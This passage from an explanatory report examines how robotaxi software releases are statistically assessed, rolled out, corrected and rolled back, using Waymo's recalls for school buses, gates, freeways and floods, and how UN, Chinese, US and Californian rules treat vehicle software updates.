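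Engineers also need to know what kind of error each event was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that monitors a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. Their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions has two failures of each kind. If a new release made no needless interventions but allowed four dangerous movements, the total would still be four, although the dangerous failures had doubled. Salako and Muhammad find that records that don't identify the kind of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

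Engineers can't be sure they have sorted the errors correctly, because after an intervention they have to simulate what would otherwise have happened, as they do when a safety driver takes over. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that the resulting labels are correct.

Simulation can also supply encounters that the early cars lack. Engineers can put a stopped school bus in front of the new release 10,000 times, varying the timing and traffic. If the release never fails, the rule of $3/M$ gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 3 in 10,000 such encounters. Engineers can also oversample rare situations and then weight each result to reflect how rarely the situation occurs on real roads, a method called importance sampling.

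However, the 3 in 10,000 figure applies only to simulated buses, in scenarios that somebody thought to include. A test for the school-bus fault was easy to write after October 2025, but in August somebody would have had to think of testing for it. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistical foundations for scenario testing, including rules for when to stop testing and estimates of the remaining risk.

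### Looking every day without raising false alarms

Engineers watching a rollout will want to check the numbers every morning. If they apply an ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks and keeps growing with more.

A sequential test avoids this. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one in the 1940s, and a simple version for driving errors compares the old rate $\lambda_0$ with a worse rate $\lambda_1$ that engineers want to catch. After $k$ errors in $M$ miles they calculate

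$$L = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{k} e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)M}$$

$L$ is how many times more probable the record is at the worse error rate than at the old one. Each error raises $L$, and each mile without an error lowers it slightly. Engineers halt the rollout if $L$ ever reaches 20.

A threshold of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often engineers look and however long they continue. If the new release is no worse than the old one, $L$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. On average she still has a dollar, so her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.

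The formula becomes $2^k e^{-M}$ for detecting a doubling from one error per million miles, with $M$ in millions of miles. Five errors in the first 470,000 miles would halt the rollout, and so would ten in the first 3.9 million. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after eight or nine million miles on average, compared with 16 million for the test that checks the data only once. A 10% group would still need about 20 weeks to drive that far, and a 1% group nearly four years.

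The test assumes that errors are independent, and some clearly aren't. Seven cars driving into the same closed lanes, as happened in the Bay Area in May 2026, would multiply $L$ by 128 in a day. That could halt a rollout even if the new release handled closures no worse than the old one. Engineers can count such a cluster as one event, but then they have less data. They also need a good estimate of the old release's error rate, which the cars still running it can partly provide.

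### How much of the old record still counts?

All these calculations assume that nothing is known about a new release, which is too harsh when most of the software is unchanged. Reliability researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues have worked out how much of the earlier record an assessor can use. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a few beliefs that can be defended with evidence. The method then finds the lowest confidence given by any detailed set of beliefs consistent with those few.

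*Driving to Safety* calculates that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The figure comes from the $3/\lambda$ rule, where $\lambda$ is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (Strigini, 2021) restates this distance as 100 vehicles driving continuously for 12.5 years.

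Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suppose that developers aimed for a death rate $\epsilon$ that is 100 times lower than the human rate $p$. Before any driving, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that they succeeded. In the worst case consistent with this, the vehicle either just meets the goal or is just worse than human drivers. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers is then

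$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

If $\theta$ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles. If $\theta$ is 10%, it takes 476 million, considerably more than the ordinary calculation gives. The lower figure is possible because of evidence gathered before the driving, such as checks on a separate safety system simple enough to verify thoroughly.

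Suppose the developers then replace this version with a new one. Zhao and colleagues assume the assessor is confident, to a degree $\phi$, that the new version is no worse than the old, and calculate how far the new version must drive without a death to reach the same 95% confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Days for a fleet driving 600,000 miles a day |
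|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | 32 |
| 80% | about 170 million | 283 |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, it needs more than twice as many miles as the old version did, even though the assessor knows more than before. This is because the assessor began with a 90% belief that the old version was 100 times safer than people, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse than its predecessor. Zhao and colleagues say that ignoring the old version's record may be unwise because it discards knowledge, although comparing the results with and without that record can be informative.

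In their model, if the old version drives far enough without a death, its good record surprisingly begins to lower confidence in the new one. The record makes it increasingly likely that the old version was extremely safe, and the worst case pairs an extremely safe old version with a new one that falls just short.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger assumption. The assessor must believe that the new version is no worse with probability $\phi$, *whatever* the old version's true failure rate was. Evidence that the old version is safe then always raises confidence in the new one. As the old version's record of safe driving grows without limit, confidence in the new version approaches $\phi$ before it has driven at all. With a long enough record, an assessor who is 99% confident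 that the new version is no worse can therefore be nearly 99% confident in its safety.

That assumption is fairer for some changes than for others. It is reasonable when a car gains an extra, independent safety monitor, because the monitor should only remove failures. It is also reasonable for the repair of a known defect, although Salako and colleagues note that bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. A new method of predicting other road users, like the one in the August 2025 release, seems closer to a replacement part from a better factory, which is usually better than the old part but may be worse in a particular case.

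An operator could estimate $\phi$ from its past releases. If three of the last 100 turned out less safe than their predecessors, 97% would be a reasonable estimate. Waymo presumably has the data for such a count but doesn't publish one.

Even a correct $\phi$ would not have protected anyone from the school-bus fault, because $\phi$ concerns the overall rate of failure, and a release can be safer overall while being worse at one thing. An assessor who wants assurance about school buses has to evaluate how the software handles them separately, and the relevant record is much smaller.

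### How fast can a rollout grow?

In a talk, Strigini (2025) used an imaginary case to explain why early operation matters so much. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certifiers were wrong. If the model completes 500 flights safely, it is very unlikely to be one of the bad ones, and the risk falls to about 1 in 135,000. If the bad models instead had a 1 in 1 million chance of an accident per flight, 500 safe flights would reveal practically nothing about which kind the model was. Similarly, a canary group quickly exposes a terrible release but provides little evidence about whether a release is slightly bad.

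In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong assessments. Their 2022 paper, *Bootstrapping confidence*, shows how to limit the damage by expanding gradually. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises their view that gradual expansion is inevitable, because claims of extreme safety always have some chance of being false.

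Their calculation starts with the assessor's confidence $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault at all. It has driven some distance without a mishap, and the operator wants to drive $k$ times that distance next. If $y$ is the chance that a faulty system would have got this far, the chance of no mishap in the next period is

$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,y^{k+1}}{P + (1-P)\,y}$$

Nobody knows $y$, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. For $k=1$ and $P$ at 82%, that value corresponds to a fault that had roughly an even chance of staying hidden. A worse fault would probably have appeared already, and a milder one would do less harm in the next period.

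| Next period's miles, as a multiple of all miles so far | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

If a rollout runs for a week on 1% of the fleet and then for a week on 10%, the second week covers ten times as many miles as the first. To be 95% confident about the second week, the operator must already be 93% confident before the first, so the first week adds very little. If the fleet instead drives no more miles with the update each week than in all earlier weeks combined, a starting confidence of 82% is enough. Starting with 1% of the fleet, a rollout at that pace would reach every vehicle in the ninth week. Waymo's November 2024 release took a similar time to spread, at seven weeks.

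A growing fleet reaches the limit of this confidence sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and the assessor can then trust them for another five times the miles they have driven. If the fleet stayed at five vehicles, those miles would last ten years. With ten new vehicles joining every month, they last about ten months. Starting at three a month for the first year extends that to about 15 months.

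The method assumes that neither the software nor the driving conditions change, and it applies only while there are no mishaps. Bishop and colleagues accept that a single mishap would destroy the confidence completely, which they think is reasonable early on, when a safe vehicle should have none. Salako and Zhao, whose model allows for failures, found that each additional one greatly increases the testing needed. Complete freedom from faults is believable only for simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. For cars on public roads, the assessor can assume a very low failure rate instead, but this approximation holds only for a limited distance.

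Frequent updates are the main obstacle for robotaxis. Bishop and colleagues think an operator could stay confident in its vehicles after an update if it could show convincingly that the change did no harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, analyze how to combine the old version's record with evidence that the change did no harm. They find that the old record helps most when the new version has driven little, as in a canary group. How much it helps depends on how strongly the analysis shows that the change is harmless.

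## Does being able to correct every vehicle at once make up for the shared risk?

Engineers only have to correct a shared defect once, which is an advantage over 4,000 separate bad habits. When a human driver causes a crash at a confusing junction, that driver may take more care in future, but most other drivers never hear of it. After a robotaxi makes the same error, engineers can update the software in every vehicle in the fleet, including those that have never been near the junction.

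Suppose 4,000 drivers each make the same mistake twice on average before learning to avoid it, for a total of 8,000 mistakes. If engineers also need two mistakes on average to find and fix the equivalent software fault, the whole fleet makes only two. New human drivers also start out inexperienced, while new robotaxis start with the corrected software. This comparison somewhat overstates the fleet's advantage, because people also learn from driving lessons and from each other, and a city can rebuild a bad junction for everyone.

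Correcting every vehicle at once helps most in a uniform fleet, because one correction suits every car. A fleet with four separate driving systems might have four sets of faults to find, with a quarter of the fleet's miles to find each set.

### Bishop's limit on the number of accidents

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, bases a mathematical argument about aircraft on this advantage. Testing can realistically show that software fails dangerously no more than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, but aviation standards allow only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If every critical system on the world's airliners failed once in 10,000 hours, with fatal results, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year, but there were actually around 40 accidents a year from all causes.

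Part of the explanation may be that engineers remove software faults once they appear. In Bishop's model, each failure gives engineers a chance $p_{diag}$ of diagnosing the fault and then a chance $p_{repair}$ of repairing it correctly. The product of the two, $p_{fix}$, is the chance that a failure leads to the fault's removal. If $p_{fix}$ is 0.5, the fault has a 50% chance of being gone after one failure and a 75% chance after two. On average it causes $1/p_{fix}$ failures in the whole fleet before engineers get rid of it. With $N$ dangerous faults, and a chance $p_{acc}$ that a dangerous failure becomes an accident,

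$$\text{expected accidents} \le \frac{N\,p_{acc}}{p_{fix}}$$

The formula does not include the failure rate or the size of the fleet. A fault that occurs twice as often is also corrected twice as soon, and a larger fleet reaches the same total earlier. The limit holds even if the tests badly underestimated the failure rate, as long as $N$ includes faults in the specification, meaning situations the designers never thought of.

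Bishop's example is an aircraft component with one dangerous fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. He sets $p_{fix}$, the chance that a repair attempt removes the fault, at only 0.1 because investigators have to reconstruct events from flight recordings. Standby systems and pilots keep $p_{acc}$, the chance that a failure causes an accident, at 0.001. If airlines ground the fleet after each failure until the repair attempt ends, the fault causes 10 failures and 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime. If aircraft keep flying and each repair takes three months, the totals rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents.

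He concludes that fixing faults lowers the average accident rate over five years nearly 80-fold. That figure seems too high, because he uses about 16 million operating hours where his own formula for a growing fleet gives about 8 million. Using 8 million hours, the reduction would be roughly 40-fold, which is still large.

Bishop (2016) reduced the conditions to three in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Something outside the software must prevent most disasters, dangerous faults must be few, and engineers must be fairly likely to fix each one they find.

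### A large fleet keeps driving during the repair

The three-month delay only doubled the number of failures because Bishop's manufacturer sold ten units a month, so few of them were in the air when the fault first appeared. A robotaxi operator may have thousands of cars on the road on that day. For a single fault and a fleet of constant size, his formula for delayed repairs becomes

$$\text{expected failures} = \frac{1}{p_{fix}} + \lambda m \Delta$$

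where $\lambda$ is the number of errors per mile, $m$ the fleet's daily mileage, and $\Delta$ the number of days between an error and the arrival of its correction on every vehicle.

Suppose a fault causes one error per million miles, $p_{fix}$ is 0.5, and a correction takes eight weeks. With 4,488 cars each driving 100 miles a day, the expected total is 27 errors, 25 of them from the delay. With 20,000 cars, the total rises to 114. The limit therefore depends on fleet size unless the operator stops its cars. For a large fleet, the speed of the repair matters far more than the chance of getting it right first time. Bishop suggests shortening the delay or limiting growth in use for a trial period.

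The school-bus fault fits this pattern. Waymo's first known event was on 22 September 2025, and all 12 citations came after it. If the company had stopped its cars that day, as in the basic model, there would have been no citations. But Waymo only worked out later that the event was the first sign of a new fault, so it had no obvious reason to stop them.

### Do Waymo's corrections fit the model?

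Engineers have to recognise a fault before they can fix it, and Waymo's recall over collisions with gates and chains shows how long that can take. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 and soon asked Waymo about seven collisions, the earliest on 4 December 2022. According to the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement and was working on new software. The company then told the agency about nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024, when part of the fleet had received the corrected software.

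One successful correction after 16 collisions would correspond to a $p_{fix}$ of about 6%. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its cars detected or responded to the barrier, so there may have been two or more faults. In that case the figure would be at least 12%, close to Bishop's guess for aircraft. Engineers can replay a robotaxi's sensor recordings, which ought to make diagnosis easier than after an incident in flight. Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions, so Waymo may have treated other problems as more urgent.

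Diagnosis can also be incomplete. The changes Waymo made after the Phoenix freeway errors of April 2026 did not prevent the Bay Area errors in May. After the May errors, according to NHTSA's copy of the recall report, the company kept its freeway restrictions until it could identify the root causes, but errors returned in the autumn.

A successful repair may reduce a fault without removing it. Waymo wrote that its gate software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of collisions. In the model, such a repair lowers the failure rate, and the remaining errors continue until another correction.

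A correction can also introduce a new fault. If each successful repair has a chance $b$ of doing this, and each new fault must also be repaired, the expected number of faults rises from $N$ to $N/(1-b)$. If $b$ is 10%, the total rises by only about 11%. None of Waymo's recall reports describes a new fault that came from a correction, but the company adds other changes to the same releases, and each of these could also cause a regression. Its school-bus hotfix contained further improvements around stopped buses, and its freeway software also changed how cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

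Ordinary releases are a bigger problem for the argument. Bishop treats $N$ as a fixed number of faults that engineers gradually remove, which suits avionics software that seldom changes. A robotaxi company keeps adding faults with new releases. If an operator sends out ten releases a year and half of them each contain a new dangerous fault, it adds five a year. With a $p_{fix}$ of 0.1, these cause 50 dangerous failures a year even with instant repairs, so the lifetime limit on failures becomes a yearly one for as long as the company continues at that rate.

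### Errors that come too fast to correct

Bishop's basic model assumes that failures happen one at a time, with a repair attempt after each. In the Bay Area, seven cars made the error on the same day, before anyone had a correction to send. If each appearance of a trigger causes $c$ errors before engineers can react, the expected total is $c/p_{fix}$, where $p_{fix}$ is the probability that a repair attempt succeeds. With $c$ at 7 and $p_{fix}$ at 0.5, the expected total is 14 errors, compared with 2 in the basic model.

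Central correction probably makes up for much of the shared risk when a fault's errors are spread over weeks, as they were with the school-bus fault. It helps much less when a trigger reaches 100 cars within an hour. Because the cars run identical software, many may make the same error, and all of those errors may be over before an engineer has looked at the first. A correction would then only limit how often the error recurs.

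How much those early errors matter depends on $p_{acc}$. Bishop's aircraft have pilots who can limit the damage, whereas a driverless car has only a backup computer and remote staff. Waymo has had 53 known errors around gates, school buses and freeway closures, and none injured anyone. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if all 53 errors were independent, the record would be consistent with a chance of injury as high as 6% per error, compared with Bishop's figure of 0.1%.

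The people on the road when a fault first appears also bear more of the risk than those who come later. Bishop acknowledged that this is true of a system's early users, and added that regulators and safety standards did not accept his kind of argument. He thought the argument might work better as support for a claim that the critical software has no dangerous faults. In his example, even if that claim were false, there would be a 98% chance that the remaining fault never caused an accident.

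### How long corrections took to reach every car

| Defect | First event Waymo listed | Software installation | Days to install | Days from first event to last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | 11 December 2023 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 23 | 32 |
| Gates and chains (NHTSA) | 4 December 2022 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 49 | 753 |
| School buses (NHTSA) | 22 September 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 12 | 56 |
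| Freeway construction zones (NHTSA) | 11 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 13 | 79 |
| Flooded roads (NHTSA) | 20 April 2026 | No date for the final remedy | Restrictions: same day | Not known |

The installation times exclude the days or months that engineers needed to find the fault, write the correction and test it. Installation took 12 of the 56 days for school buses and 49 of the 753 days for gates. Installing the software overnight would have saved less than a quarter of the total time in either case.

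Recall dates are also a poor measure of how quickly a fleet is corrected. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面, 2026) reports that the recall over police hand signals covers cars with software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Waymo filed the recall two months after that update.

Some of the installation time is spent waiting for vehicles to return to the depot. Waymo said engineers would carry out the flood repair on each vehicle there, according to the local news site SFist (2026). Robotaxis presumably go back at least once a day to charge, so this would explain a day or two. Most of the 12 or 13 days in the urgent cases probably came from deliberately installing the fix in stages. By comparison, Tesla began sending out its 2021 correction within two days of the faulty update.

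### The flood recall of 2026

Waymo opened in San Antonio in February 2026. In early April, floodwater stranded one of its empty cars near McCullough Avenue, according to *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026). On 20 April, another empty car slowed for floodwater on a 40 mph road but drove in anyway, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek.

Waymo changed its weather controls and maps that day for all 3,791 driverless vehicles, which used its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The chronology in the recall report NHTSA published starts on 20 April and omits the car stranded two weeks earlier. That car may have been on a slower road or had a different problem. If the cause was the same, Waymo missed a chance to act before the more dangerous event.

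On 11 May NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required an amended report describing it. By then Waymo was running cars in San Antonio again, but without customers, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo used National Weather Service alerts, among other information, to decide when to keep its cars away from flood-prone roads. A storm flooded streets before the service issued a flash-flood warning, and an empty Waymo car drove into the water and got stuck.

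Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the city's newspaper, was riding in another car. She told AJC (2026) that it got stuck three times and turned a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours. It pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for several minutes. Finally, it chose the lane with more water under a bridge, although traffic in the other lane was getting through.

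Her account suggests that Waymo had described the problem too narrowly. The recall concerned cars that slowed for water on faster roads but did not stop. Her car was in a church car park, and the second time it apparently did not slow down. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main. Weather restrictions do not help with such floods, so the car has to recognise the water and stay out of it.

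The next day Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, in addition to San Antonio. In TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, approved of the pause but said a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather. He expected Waymo to need more bad-weather data, probably from supervised driving. Restrictions that keep cars away from floods make that data harder to collect.

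Waymo did not resume passenger service in San Antonio until September. By then it had adjusted its weather alerts and updated the software to detect floodwater better and steer around it, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo opened the service there to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

Floods caused trouble again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco, where several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The jams alone don't show that the old defect remained, since a car that correctly stops in front of deep water also blocks the street. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day. It did so again on 23 November, before the storms in the Thanksgiving forecast arrived (ABC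 News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

No amended recall report appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the software Waymo had installed by September was the final remedy. Seven months after the car went into the creek, the company still relied partly on keeping its cars off the road. Its first restrictions took effect within hours because engineers needed to know only roughly where and when floods occur, which is much easier than teaching a car to assess floodwater.

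### When is a fast correction better than a staged one?

Releasing a correction to a few cars at a time protects the rest of the fleet if the correction is bad, but when it works, the last cars to receive it drive longer with a known fault that the operator could have removed sooner.

Suppose a fleet of 4,488 cars drives about 450,000 miles a day and has a known fault that causes one error per 1.5 million miles, or 0.3 a day. The operator can install a correction across the fleet at an even rate over either one day or 12 days. The correction removes the known fault but has a 5% chance of containing a new one. Engineers would discover the new fault after four days and withdraw the release.

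| Expected errors | Over 1 day | Over 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| If the correction is sound | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| If it has a new fault, 10 times as frequent as the old one | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| If it has a new fault, 100 times as frequent | 105 | 21 |
| Average, with a 5% chance of the 10-fold fault | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Average, with a 5% chance of the 100-fold fault | 5.4 | 2.8 |

The fast release is better on average unless the new fault would cause more than about 38 times as many errors as the old one. That threshold rises to nearly 200 times if 1% of corrections are bad, and falls to about 9 times if 20% are bad. An operator in a hurry may test less, which makes a bad correction more likely, so the fast release is best for a small change that engineers understand well.

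The example overstates the risk of the fast release a little, because a fault that caused 30 errors a day across a whole fleet would probably be discovered well before the fourth day. If the new fault were rare but severe, four days might not be enough to discover it under either plan, and staging would offer less protection than it does in the table. The calculation also works with errors weighted by the harm they do. Correcting cars that drive past children getting off a bus is more urgent than correcting cars that hit garden gates, which can wait for a careful rollout even if it takes 49 days.

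Restricting operations can remove much of the conflict. If the operator avoids 90% of the known errors by keeping its cars away from the trigger while it installs the correction, the averages for a 10-fold fault become 0.5 for the fast release and 0.3 for the staged one. Staging is then better because few of the known errors occur during the wait.

Waymo worked this way with its freeway software in June 2026. This meant lost service, and Bay Area passengers waited longest. Freeway trips there were only about to resume at the end of July, a month after the last car had the software (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

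### When rollback does not help

Returning to an earlier release works only if that release lacks the fault. Waymo dated the software affected by the gate, flood and freeway construction zone defects back to 17 March 2022. If the defects were that old, every release the company might have restored had them too, so it needed a new release or a restriction. The school-bus fault was a regression, so Waymo did have an older release without it.

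Rollback becomes harmful when the older release has a worse fault than the newer one. If the June freeway software had turned out to make cars brake too sharply at pedestrian crossings, restoring the previous release would have fixed the braking but also brought back the cars' tendency to drive into construction zones. Waymo could have restored the old release fairly safely while its cars were kept off freeways, but once freeway trips had resumed, it would have had to restrict them again first.

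The same difficulty arises if a problem appears in the new software halfway through a safety correction. If 2,000 cars have the new version and 2,000 the old, each half of the fleet has a known fault. Stopping the installation leaves both faults in place, and rolling it back gives every car the old one. Engineers have to compare the two error rates with months of evidence about the old fault and perhaps a few days of evidence about the new one.

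An old release can also become unusable as the fleet changes. It may not be able to read the latest maps or work with a replacement sensor, and it may never have run on the newest vehicles. An operator that wants rollback as a safeguard therefore has to keep testing the old release against these changes.

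## What do regulators require of software updates to vehicles?

Waymo needed no federal approval to send out its school-bus hotfix or the faulty release before it. American law applies mostly after a defect has been discovered, while China's regulators must be told about an update beforehand. The UN's main rule on software updates, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, is mostly a check of the manufacturer's procedures. That rule, US recall law and California's permit rules all let the company decide whether to stage a rollout and how many versions to run.

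### UN Regulation No. 156

Under a 1958 UN treaty, countries agree on technical rules for vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the negotiations. An approval covers a whole vehicle type, but an update can change how an approved system behaves years after the sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) addresses this problem.

A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The procedures must identify the vehicles that should get an update, check that it suits their hardware and existing software, and find out which other systems depend on the one being changed. The last check should catch faults like Jeep's in 2025, when a change to one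 component disrupted another.

For each update, the manufacturer then works out whether it affects anything that an approval covers. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. A two-line change to the steering software may therefore need approval even if a completely new media player does not.

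The regulation also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN, which links a vehicle's software to a particular approval. For example, steering comes under UN Regulation No. 79, so the number for steering software starts with "RX79" and the rest identifies the version, according to UL, a certification company. UL recommends a unique number for each version, but the regulation requires a new one only when a change leads to a new or extended approval. Two slightly different builds can therefore share a number, so an engineer tracing a regression would also need to know the exact build.

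Countries are still working out how to apply the revised version of the regulation. *UN R156*, on the vehicle-rule tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a paper on two points of interpretation. According to the paper, updating vehicles already on the road requires an identification number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update. The paper also proposes that manufacturers no longer declare each change of software version separately, because they now declare versions elsewhere in their approval documents.

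If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. This covers a failed installation, such as Rivian's in 2023. Waymo's August 2025 release installed properly, but vehicles running it drove past school buses. The regulation does not require manufacturers to be able to roll back such a release. It also does not address staged rollouts, and it neither requires nor forbids different versions in one fleet. The required check against each vehicle's existing software suggests that the drafters expected software to differ between vehicles.

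Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard. This international standard covers software update engineering, including the campaigns in which companies distribute updates. Companies can use it to organise the procedures that Regulation 156 requires. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, so it does not by itself legally require an operator to stage updates, keep a rollback ready or run any particular mix of versions.

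### The new UN rules for automated driving

Regulation 156 covers update management and does not test how well a vehicle drives itself. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries in the 1958 treaty, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which the United States and other countries would have to write into their own law.

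Despite the June vote, Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object. The European Union already has its own approval procedure for driverless systems, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

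UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validating vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in service. After a software update, somebody has to judge whether the argument in the safety case still holds, whereas an authority could repeat a fixed test on the new release.

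UN approval rules normally require a manufacturer to report any change that affects the approved type, and the authority then decides whether the approval needs extending. It is much less clear when a retrained driving model has changed enough to count as such a change. A workshop on applying the new rules first met on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. How manufacturers stage updates, roll them back and mix versions across a fleet will presumably depend on what each one puts in its safety case and what the authority asks for.

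Monitoring vehicles in service could reveal a bad update if regulators choose the right measurements. In October the European Commission presented tests of such measurements on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so about 83% of the time. Neither of these measurements nor a count of hard braking would have revealed the school-bus fault.

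Britain has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system (ADS) as a separate unit, which several vehicle types could then use without repeated assessments. This would save work, but it would also make it easier for one ADS and its defects to spread through the vehicles of several companies.

### China: permission before release

In February 2025 China's industry ministry and its market regulator, which supervises recalls, issued a joint notice on connected vehicles. The law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* says the notice is meant to tighten control over vehicles with driver assistance and over-the-air updates. The notice took effect on 28 February, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

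China requires regulatory approval for updates related to autonomous driving, so that carmakers cannot use them to conceal defects or avoid liability, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. An over-the-air update can also count as a recall. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars because their motorway assistance might not give enough warning in extreme situations, and the remedy was an over-the-air update.

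China's market regulator proposed further rules in August 2025. The draft would require companies to file updates before sending them out and test each version thoroughly, and would ban using updates to hide defects, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. Consultation closed on 15 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists no final text. China Daily later reported that the regulator also planned a reporting system for over-the-air updates. A separate mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, which resembles Regulation 156, began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026.

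Companies that must file an update or get it approved don't necessarily have to stage the rollout or keep an older release ready, but the requirement may discourage them from running several versions at once. The August draft would require a vehicle's driver assistance to match the approved upgrade, so a company with four versions on the road would presumably have to file all four.

### The United States: recall after the fact

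American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve software before its release. Once a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April 2026, and the company filed its report the following Friday, the last day allowed.

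The deadline starts when the company itself decides that a defect exists, so the company has considerable discretion over when to file. Waymo had corrected its software for gates and chains months before it filed that recall. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it disagrees with the company, but by then the software has usually been on the road for some time.

Recall law has no rules on staged rollouts, rollback or the mix of versions in a fleet. It would work for a fleet running several versions, because a recall can cover only the vehicles with a particular release.

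Binding federal rules on updates don't seem close. NHTSA (2026) invited comments on the UN's draft to help form the government's position, including on possible domestic action. In July 2026 it also began work on new guidance for automated driving that may cover "post-deployment enhancement", but the guidance will be voluntary and comments are open until July 2027.

### California: approval for new places, not new software

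California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless vehicles need in the state. According to Inside Global Tech, it finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, and the Teamsters union has vowed to challenge them in court.

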